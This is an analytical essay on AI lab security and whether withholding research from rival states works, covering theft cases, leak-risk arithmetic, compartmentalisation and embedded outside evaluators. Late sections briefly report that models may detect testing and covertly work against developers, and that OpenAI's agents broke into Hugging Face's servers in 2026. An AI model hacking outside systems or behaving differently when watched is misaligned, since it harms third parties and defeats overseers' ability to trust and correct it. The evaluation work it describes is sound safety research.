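Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended protection from SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. Even SL4 was not meant to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. OpenAI's April 2025 framework described security controls but didn't list attackers, so readers could not easily tell which attackers the company expected to stop.

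A lab may be better defended than it has promised to be. But Anthropic and xAI left out of their promises the attackers that people cite when they argue for withholding research from China. The promises also mainly covered models and their weights, so a company could keep them and still have its training methods stolen.

### The Google engineer

Thiergart cited Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, as an example of how much labs still had to improve their security. His case is the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software in its data centres. On 21 May 2022 he began copying confidential documents to a personal Google account.

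He took engineering information about how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files. The Wire China reported that, after further investigation, they put the total at over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, containing 105 alleged trade secrets. Nobody has said he took model weights.

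Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files, and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting stripped out the author names and folder locations that the company's software used to recognise confidential material. When Ding went to China, he left his badge with an intern, who swiped it so that Ding seemed to be in the office. Google's systems were recording his laptop's location, but nobody compared it with the badge swipes.

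Google first detected Ding's uploads in early December 2023, more than 18 months after he started, when its security staff found 66 files. An investigator interviewed him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Later that month, an outsider told Google that Ding had presented his own AI company to investors in Beijing. Google found his other uploads only after this tip. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing.

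Ding was therefore caught largely because he advertised. In one slide of a presentation, he said that his team had developed Google's computing platform and would "replicate and upgrade it". A spy who wanted only to pass documents to an intelligence service would have had no reason to give such a presentation, and without it Google might never have reopened the case.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence and upheld the rest, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. The evidence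 suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) counts five Chinese entities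 on the list. The sanctions show what the US government believes about these companies, but they do not prove the state link that the judge found unproven.

Both sides of the argument about publication can use this case. Sceptics of withholding can point out that one mid-level employee got past the security of a company known for good security, using an app that came with his laptop. Google's decision not to publish the documents did not stop him, because his job already gave him access to them.

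Defenders of withholding publication can reply that the documents are not known to have gone beyond one man's account and personal computer. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone, or that he even opened them after uploading them. If Google had published them, any chip designer in China could have read them.

The documents also might not have helped a competitor much. An expert witness said it was very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 alleged secrets. He was testifying for the defence, but some Chinese companies had doubts too, before anyone knew about the theft. A recruiter told Ding that one employer worried about his experience because Google's systems were mostly built in-house and its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. An investment firm turned down the first company he worked with because its pitch left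 too many technical points unexplained.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, says the breach exposed details of how OpenAI designed its systems. The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

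Of the known cases, this one is the most relevant to the dispute about publication, because the hacker read what OpenAI's engineers told each other and took the kind of knowledge that a paper might contain. It also happened at about the time OpenAI published its GPT-4 report without the model's architecture or training method, sharing less with readers than it once had.

But engineers writing in a forum leave out much of what they all already know, so a full paper on GPT-4 would probably still have taught this hacker something. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much, since the company has not published what the hacker saw.

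OpenAI executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and posed no threat to national security. The public learned of the breach more than a year later, and only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

### State hackers at Microsoft

A state was certainly involved in the thefts of email from Microsoft. In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on many Microsoft accounts until they got into an old test account that lacked a second login check. They used it to reach the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft noticed on 12 January 2024 and told the public a week later. In March it said the hackers had used information from the emails to get into some of its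 source code.

Chinese state hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key earlier in 2023 to pass as legitimate users and read the email of American officials. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and a US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

These cases show that intelligence services can get into one of the largest companies in AI, and the Russian hackers did it with a technique an amateur could use. Neither case proves that a service took AI research. The Russian hackers seem to have first looked for what Microsoft knew about them, and the Chinese hackers wanted government email. Microsoft's policy on publishing research made no difference to either group, because neither was after anything Microsoft would have put in a paper.

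An older operation by the same Russian group better shows how spies use their access. Beginning in 2019, the group hid a back door in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers explored just over 200 of them, or about one in 90, including Microsoft, several US government departments and the security firm FireEye. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a person controlled each of these intrusions. That does not fit well with Andreessen's picture of spies who download everything every night. AI could change this by doing the hackers' manual work, letting a service search many more of the networks it can enter.

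### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In April 2026, outsiders started using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking and that the company had decided not to release to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a small group from a private online forum got access on the same day Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test the model.

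One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, Fortune (2026) reported. The group guessed the model's online location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training. The group used the model for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

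Nobody has linked the group to a state. Its members used a model, but there are no reports that they obtained its weights or learned how Anthropic had trained it. Anthropic does not publish its training methods, which would have kept the group from learning them. But the group could have collected the model's answers for distillation, and its access shows that keeping a model off the market does not guarantee that only approved customers can reach it.

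The group relied on one company's contractor and on data from another company's breach. RAND's levels describe how well a lab protects its weights, but a lab could score well on them while a supplier exposes its models or documents.

### What the absence of a known theft can show

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. The Mythos episode does not change that, because the group used the model where it was running and, as far as anyone knows, took no copy. Nor do the 2026 US accusations against Chinese companies, which concerned distillation.

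By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly two, that had leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The people who leaked the models had received them with permission, so these cases are compatible with the finding that nobody is known to have broken in and stolen one.

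Comparing Chinese models with American ones is a poor way to tell whether spies have got into the labs. An insider told Gladstone AI that a security official at one lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. But a service that stole a model would have good reasons not to release a recognisable copy, and it might use what it learned only in secret projects. A resemblance would not show that spies had got in either, because the Chinese developers may have distilled the American model, hired people who knew the method, or found the method themselves, as DeepSeek probably did with R1.

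The lack of publicly known thefts is stronger evidence that none has happened if thefts usually come to light. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a state has stolen a lab's secrets once or never. If 90 per cent of such thefts stay hidden, learning that none is publicly known should lower their estimate of the chance of a theft from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. If only half stay hidden, the estimate should fall to 33 per cent.

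Nobody knows how often such thefts happen, but the known cases suggest that one can easily stay hidden for a long time. The SolarWinds hackers went undetected for about 14 months. Google took more than 18 months to notice Ding's theft, although he was not a professional spy. Even after a company discovers a breach, it may keep quiet, as OpenAI did, and Nevo said that private companies often play down what they have lost. Microsoft quickly announced a breach in 2024, but as a listed company it had to tell investors about serious breaches, a duty OpenAI did not have in 2023.

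The silence is stronger evidence against large-scale theft than against a single theft. If a state had carried out 20 separate thefts, each with a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden, the chance that all 20 stayed hidden would be only 12 per cent. Someone who initially thought such a campaign 50 per cent likely should lower that to about 11 per cent. This weakens Andreessen's claim of nightly downloads and Edouard Harris's claim of routine theft, but it doesn't rule them out, because a spy with one undiscovered way in can steal many times, and those thefts then stay hidden or are discovered together.

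The lack of public cases is even weaker evidence that insights haven't leaked, because a lab may never learn that an engineer explained a training method over dinner. An intelligence agency might find out by spying on the recipient, but announcing it could reveal the agency's source. The US government has publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, so it would have had some reason to publicise a proven break-in too. It has not done so, which is modest evidence against the boldest claims of theft.

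## Do fewer copies and fewer readers make theft harder?

Even a state that can break into a frontier lab would find it easier to read the lab's papers. Anyone can download a paper for free the day it comes out, without risking arrest, and the result in it has already been tested and explained. To get an unpublished result, a state has to pay spies or hackers, risk their getting caught, and make sense of whatever they bring back. Defenders of withholding can make this argument while admitting that lab security is poor.

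### What theft costs a state

A recent arrest shows the risk of getting caught. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to hire him for a new AI business in Saudi Arabia. Those contacts don't show that the Saudi government ordered the recording, and the charges are unproven. If they are true, he risked prison for hours of recordings that someone would still have had to search for useful information.

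AsiaOne reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, which was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers. A thief would have had to pick out the few files that mattered. AI agents are eroding this protection because they can now search that much code. Engineers may also never have written down some of what makes a method work.

Spies' time is also limited. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wanted a successful attack on Anthropic to cost more than training one's own model, but that the company had not reached that goal. He added that attacks damage diplomatic relations and use up a state's "very sparse resources".

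In the same interview Amodei agreed that models such as Claude 2 and GPT-4 had cost roughly $100 million to train. That is ten times RAND's upper limit for a leading state's routine operation and a tenth of its limit for a top-priority one. To meet Amodei's goal, a lab had to defeat every routine operation but could remain vulnerable to the most expensive ones. This goal gets harder to meet as training costs rise. For an algorithmic insight, the comparison would be with the cost of discovering it independently, which could be small if competitors are already close.

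Withholding a result can also limit how many states get it. A published paper reaches all of them, including those with little ability to spy, while a state that steals the result has reason to keep it from its own rivals. This benefit disappears if companies in that state publish what they learn. DeepSeek released a paper on R1's training method, and a company could also publish a method that spies had given it.

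Secrets compete for spies' attention only if spies have to steal each one separately, so this is the weakest part of the argument. Linwei Ding used a single job at Google to copy documents that prosecutors said contained 105 trade secrets. Getting in may also take little money or skill. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) thought that a fairly amateur attempt to steal important insights from an American lab, such as bribing an office cleaner with $5,000, might well succeed. That is a forecaster's guess, but RAND's experts also thought that amateurs could use several of the known techniques. Stealing a secret always takes more effort than reading about it, but perhaps not much more at a badly organised lab.

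### Who can still read a withheld result

Withholding a paper keeps the result from outside readers, such as academics, competitors and foreign governments, but every employee and supplier who could already read it still can.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and training method from the public in 2023. But five people told Reuters that anyone inside the company with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the chat service Slack. Some employees had warned the company's leaders and board that foreign governments could get sensitive information fairly easily.

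OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository does not hold model weights or all of its code. OpenAI and one of the five sources said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work, so it is unclear how many employees could read its most valuable methods. Access controls may have reduced that number, but the decision not to publish could not have.

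Withholding publication may even put more pressure on employees, because spies have more reason to bribe an engineer for a method they can't find in a paper.

Aschenbrenner guessed that, of the thousands of people with access to the labs' most important secrets, only dozens at a given lab needed the key details of any one breakthrough, although more needed the general idea. If he was right, a lab could revoke most insiders' access to those details without cutting off anyone who needs them.

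As evidence that this can work, he cited what several people had told him about quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. Their example suggests that a secret can be kept even when it is easy to repeat.

The comparison with trading firms is weaker as a guide to stopping theft by states. The evidence is second-hand, and firms whose secrets got out are less likely to be cited as examples. A trading firm can also often notice a leak, because its profits tend to fall when a competitor copies its strategy, whereas a lab may notice nothing when a foreign service learns its training method. The usual thief in finance is another company, which has to worry about lawsuits. Aschenbrenner used the comparison mainly for ordinary commercial espionage.

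### How a lab can divide its secrets

Compartmentalization means dividing secret work so that each person can reach only the part they need. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said Anthropic had recently begun doing this with "compute multipliers", its name for design improvements that make training more efficient. It told people about a multiplier only if they needed to know, so very few people could leak them all, though more could leak one. He encouraged other companies to do the same. In a company of 1,000 people where everyone knows every secret, he said, "I guarantee you have a leaker" and a spy.

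Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle of their insight security levels (ISLs), and they illustrate it with a fictional lab. One team has developed a training recipe that produces equally capable models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, on another team, chooses training data and needs to know how her choice affects the recipe's efficiency. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the lab encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee who logs in can still read the recipe.

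| Level | How the lab separates the work | How Chen gets her answer | What a thief finds in her team's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISL2** | Managers share research only with those who need it | The recipe team's leader sends a summary | Her team's own work and the summary |
| **ISL3** | Codenamed compartments, with software that enforces access lists | A cleared researcher writes a summary without the techniques, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert | Her team's own work and a less revealing summary |
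| **ISL4** | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden marker | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy |
| **ISL5** | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on a storage device | The same, with no digital route to any other compartment |

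At ISL2 the system relies on managers' discipline, so a well-meaning colleague can still send Chen the full recipe. At ISL3 software enforces the limits on access, and an employee who asks for material from many compartments leaves a record. At ISL4 the encryption should hold even if a thief controls every server that Chen's team uses.

At ISL5 Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she can't tell a recruiter whom to approach. A state has to mount a separate operation against each compartment, by recruiting someone inside it or breaking into its building. The effort needed to steal everything therefore rises with the number of compartments. The argument about spies' limited time applies here, because a state now has to choose which secrets to pursue.

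The lab's own AI tools can undo some of these restrictions on access. RAND's team warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show users material they have no permission to see. AsiaOne reports that, according to prosecutors, the engineer charged over the recorder used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A tool that searches all of a lab's documents could find research just as easily.

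### What compartments cost researchers

The first two levels impose little burden. ISL3 roughly matches what security-conscious defence contractors already do. Under ISL3, researchers can't use their own devices or plug in removable drives, and the lab monitors their behaviour for signs of theft.

Starting at ISL4, the lab restricts employees' foreign travel, requires them to report certain relationships, and lets them work remotely only from approved fixed locations. It also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, which is a serious loss when AI writes much of a lab's code. ISL5 bans all remote work on insights and may require living quarters on site. Its rules allow no exceptions, even when a critical system is down.

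RAND's lists don't include formal review of what employees publish until ISL4, after dozens of other measures. The lists assume that a lab has already decided which insights to protect, so they don't imply that a lab at ISL2 should publish its secrets. But a lab that reviews every paper while letting most of its staff read the research has adopted a later measure without the earlier ones.

Compartments also hinder research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which is hard when nobody is allowed to belong to two of the most secret compartments. The summary Chen receives may answer her question but leave out the detail that would have led her to ask a better question.

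OpenAI has tried to limit who knows about its projects through a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times. Employees could work only on projects for which they had clearance. Staff working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, though rumours about it still got out.

Some OpenAI staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing," according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the system.

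RAND's experts strongly agreed that protecting insights takes serious compartmentalisation, but they argued over the measures that would hurt productivity and company culture most. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security had serious drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the protection justified those drawbacks for a particular organisation, a judgement RAND leaves to the labs.

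A lab's answer probably depends on its competition with other labs. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries. OpenAI may now be giving security more priority. One of AsiaOne's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

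### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much a lab gains by cutting the number of people who know a secret. The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose *n* people hold the secret and each has an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a given year. The chance that one person keeps quiet is 1 - *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 - *p*)^*n*. Suppose there is also a chance *c* that someone breaks into a shared system and exposes everything on it. The secret survives the year only if every holder keeps quiet and the system holds, so the chance of a leak is:

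**1 - (1 - c)(1 - p)^n**

Let *p* be 0.1 per cent. The table compares a lab where 2,000 people know the secret with one where 50 do.

| Yearly chance of a network breach | 2,000 holders | 50 holders |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 86% | 5% |
| **10%** | 88% | 14% |
| **50%** | 93% | 52% |

If the network were perfectly safe, cutting the number of people who hold the secret from 2,000 to 50 would almost eliminate the risk of theft. But if the network has a 50 per cent chance of being breached, the lab is still more likely than not to lose the secret after the same cut. Cutting the number again, from 50 to 10, would lower the risk only from 52 to just over 50 per cent, because trusting fewer people can't reduce the risk below the chance of a network breach.

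Having many insiders also limits how much better security can reduce the risk of theft. If a lab with 2,000 holders cut the chance of a breach from 50 to 10 per cent, its total risk would fall only from 93 to 88 per cent. To get down to 14 per cent, it would have to cut the number of holders as well.

Publication makes disclosure certain, so the table also gives the chance that withholding keeps a secret for a year. This is 7 per cent at the weakest lab, 48 per cent with only 50 holders, and 86 per cent with a safer network as well. But many secrets don't need to last a year. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the chance of keeping a secret for four months, about as long as OpenAI's lead with o1, is 41 per cent at the weakest lab and 78 per cent at the lab with 50 holders and the same weak network.

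A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a leak per person is about four times the highest rate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which used a related formula to estimate how long large groups can keep a secret. Grimes calculated yearly rates per person of between about 4 in a million and 2.45 in 10,000 from three exposed scandals, including the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. At the highest rate, 2,000 insiders would have a 39 per cent chance of a leak in a year, not 86 per cent. But Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that made people look good at keeping secrets, and he studied leaks that exposed a scandal to the public, whereas a spy has reason to leak quietly and a foreign service may pay for the leak.

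Dean assumes a much higher rate, in which about 0.5 per cent of the employees with broad access to an American lab's secrets are already leaking to the other side. The 0.1 per cent figure is also an assumption. At rates as low as Grimes's, a weak network would be by far the bigger problem, while at rates nearer Dean's, a lab with 2,000 people holding the secret would almost certainly lose it however well it secured its network.

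The assumption that people leak independently probably makes small groups look safer than they are. If only 50 people hold a valuable secret and a foreign service knows who they are, it can concentrate on them. If that raised each person's yearly chance of leaking from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the group's yearly risk would rise from 5 to 39 per cent, even if the network were perfectly secure. Codenames and hidden staff lists are therefore more useful than they may seem.

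The 50 per cent chance of a breach is also invented, but breaking into a shared system can be fairly quick. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the company's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they combined two critical flaws to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those employees used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had access to the repository. The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped there, without reading the source code.

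A breach may not expose everything a lab holds. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 is not thought to have obtained any algorithms or training data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Compartments with separate encryption keys are meant to limit exposure in the same way, so they can lower the risk from a breach as well as the number of readers.

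### When a state will pay any price

Sceptics can reply that limiting copies and readers makes no difference when a powerful state wants a secret badly enough. In RAND's fictional lab, the training recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power. A state that needed those savings could spend $10 million on an operation with a one-in-ten chance of success and still expect to come out ahead, so making theft somewhat more expensive won't deter it.

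Amodei conceded much of this in 2023. If stealing Anthropic's weights were a state's top priority, he said, "They would succeed." Anthropic had about 150 employees then and has had three years to improve, but Dean doubted that even strict limits on access would be enough. He thought that if an American lab cut the number of employees with privileged access to 200, the group would still be likely to include a spy or someone under coercion. If each of the 200 had a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them was compromised would be 63 per cent.

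The argument that withholding makes theft harder is therefore weakest for a major breakthrough that China wants, that an employee could explain in a few sentences, and that is stored on a system many people can access. People who argue for withholding research usually have this kind of secret in mind. Withholding it might still delay China by some months, which could be enough if the insight would soon be out of date.

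The argument is stronger for results that wouldn't justify a spying operation of their own, provided the lab stores them separately. A spy who breaks into a shared repository for an important result can take the lesser ones too. If each result is in its own compartment, most of the lesser ones are probably safe even from China, because its spies would pursue more valuable targets. The argument is also stronger for a complicated training system than for a simple trick, because a thief has to steal and understand more.

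Among states, the argument applies best to those that can run only a few serious operations and have other uses for them. But many of these states lack the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training recipe, although they could sell it to someone better equipped, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Withholding a secret that takes a huge data centre to exploit protects it from a fairly small group of countries that are rich enough to build the data centre but lack the spies to steal the method.

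Some insights need no such resources. Techniques for improving a finished model can be cheap, and a small team can apply them to a model that anyone can download. If such a technique made it easier to build a weapon, publishing it would make it available to poor states and private groups that could not have stolen it. Withholding it could keep it from nearly all of them, even if Chinese intelligence already had a copy.

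## Whom does withholding publication shut out?

Sceptics say that withholding papers mainly hurts academics, safety researchers and allied institutions, because they, unlike spies, won't steal the research. Frontier labs also keep unreleased models and internal records to themselves and have far more computing power than any university, so publishing more papers would solve only part of these groups' problem.

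| Group | What a paper would help it do | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| **Academics** | Check a result, build on it and teach it | Computing power to repeat large experiments |
| **Safety researchers** | Look for flaws in a training method and study it in small models | Access to the lab's own models, monitoring records and staff |
| **Allied governments and security teams** | Anticipate new abilities and prepare for them | Early access to the models that have those abilities |

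### Academics

For the most expensive research, lack of money limits academics more than lack of papers does. A university with the full recipe for GPT-4 could not have afforded to repeat the training, but its researchers could have examined the reasoning behind the recipe, taught it to students and tried parts of it on small models.

The missing paper matters more when a technique is cheap to use, as many post-training methods are. Outsiders could only guess from clues how OpenAI had trained o1 until DeepSeek published its method for R1. Several other groups then tried to reproduce that method. DeepSeek's release of R1's weights also helped, but nobody could have tested the method without a description of it.

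This also weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that academia is "surprisingly irrelevant" to frontier progress. Academics may contribute less partly because labs stopped publishing their current methods.

### What wartime secrecy did to later inventions

The best measurements of how secrecy affects later research come from American patents in the Second World War. The economist Daniel Gross, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), studied a law of July 1940 that let the US patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret. An inventor who received an order could not get a patent, disclose the invention or appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for disobeying. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, about one for every 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Most orders stayed in force until 30 November 1945, when the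 office lifted all but several hundred of the remaining orders.

Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government records, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after the war. He could not simply compare secret patents with open ones, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, and those attract more citations anyway.

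Gross relied instead on the fact that most orders ended at about the same time. An invention filed in 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for a few months at most. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with open ones in the same technical class, then checked whether the gap between them changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

Longer secrecy reduced later citations to patents by inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Relative to open patents of the same age and class, their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had stayed secret longer. They also received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference came mainly from citing inventions filed three or four years after the secret patents, and then it faded.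 Gross therefore thinks that long secrecy led to a "lost generation" of follow-on work, but that inventors did not forget the ideas for good.

Gross found no significant effect for the research office's contractors, or for contractors and other inventors taken together. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. This may be why secrecy did less harm to work that built on their inventions, though he did not test that explanation directly. If it is right, a lab could avoid some of the harm of withholding by sharing results privately with the right people.

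Secrecy also affected the inventors. Firms that received many secrecy orders tended to leave the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without research contracts. Gross also searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946.

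We can learn little about AI labs from that part of the study, because a wartime inventor lost the patent and often the chance to sell the invention, whereas a lab that withholds a paper keeps using and selling what it found. The loss of follow-on work is a closer parallel, but still a rough one. Patent examiners added most of the citations in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions were related, but not that the later inventor had read about the earlier one. The wartime secrets also lasted for years, while DeepSeek matched and published o1's method within months.

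Gross also tested whether the orders kept technology out of public view. He traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Those from secret patents suddenly became more common in 1945, both in other patents and in books that Google has scanned. This is good evidence that the orders kept the technology from the public, but Gross's method could not show whether foreign intelligence services had learned about it, because spies don't publish what they read.

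### Safety researchers

Safety researchers look for flaws in AI systems and ways to correct them. Much of the information they lack is not what a rival state would most want to steal. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. They thought the public knew too little about how companies acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. A lab could reveal a good deal about its safety tests without explaining how it makes training cheaper.

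Sometimes, though, the same evidence is useful for both safety and competition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a lab that automates its research might improve its models faster than anyone can check them. But competitors would also like to have evidence about what speeds up research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The redactions kept this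 evidence from outside experts, who might have interpreted it better.

METR published a second assessment the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. Someone with only the public version would have had much less evidence to judge whether METR was right.

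Other safety work depends on access that no paper can provide. Outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, so its good behaviour is less informative. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

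### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have started offering a few outsiders access instead of publishing. In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable, but that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see that information and publish their conclusions about the risks.

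Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic started giving independent researchers employee-level access with six people from METR. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

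OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their jobs and terms differ. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings. Apollo described its project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

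| Evaluator | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information; Apollo can use staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently |
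| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three can tell the public how redactions affected their work. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from seeking a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

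Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the scheme fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond what the agreement covers. Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

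For the evaluators, this access can be better than a paper. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models and inspect records of earlier training runs, neither of which a lab would be likely to publish. For everyone else, it is a partial substitute. The public gets conclusions from a few organisations the labs have accepted, but a graduate student can't reproduce the experiments or notice a flaw that evaluators weren't hired to look for.

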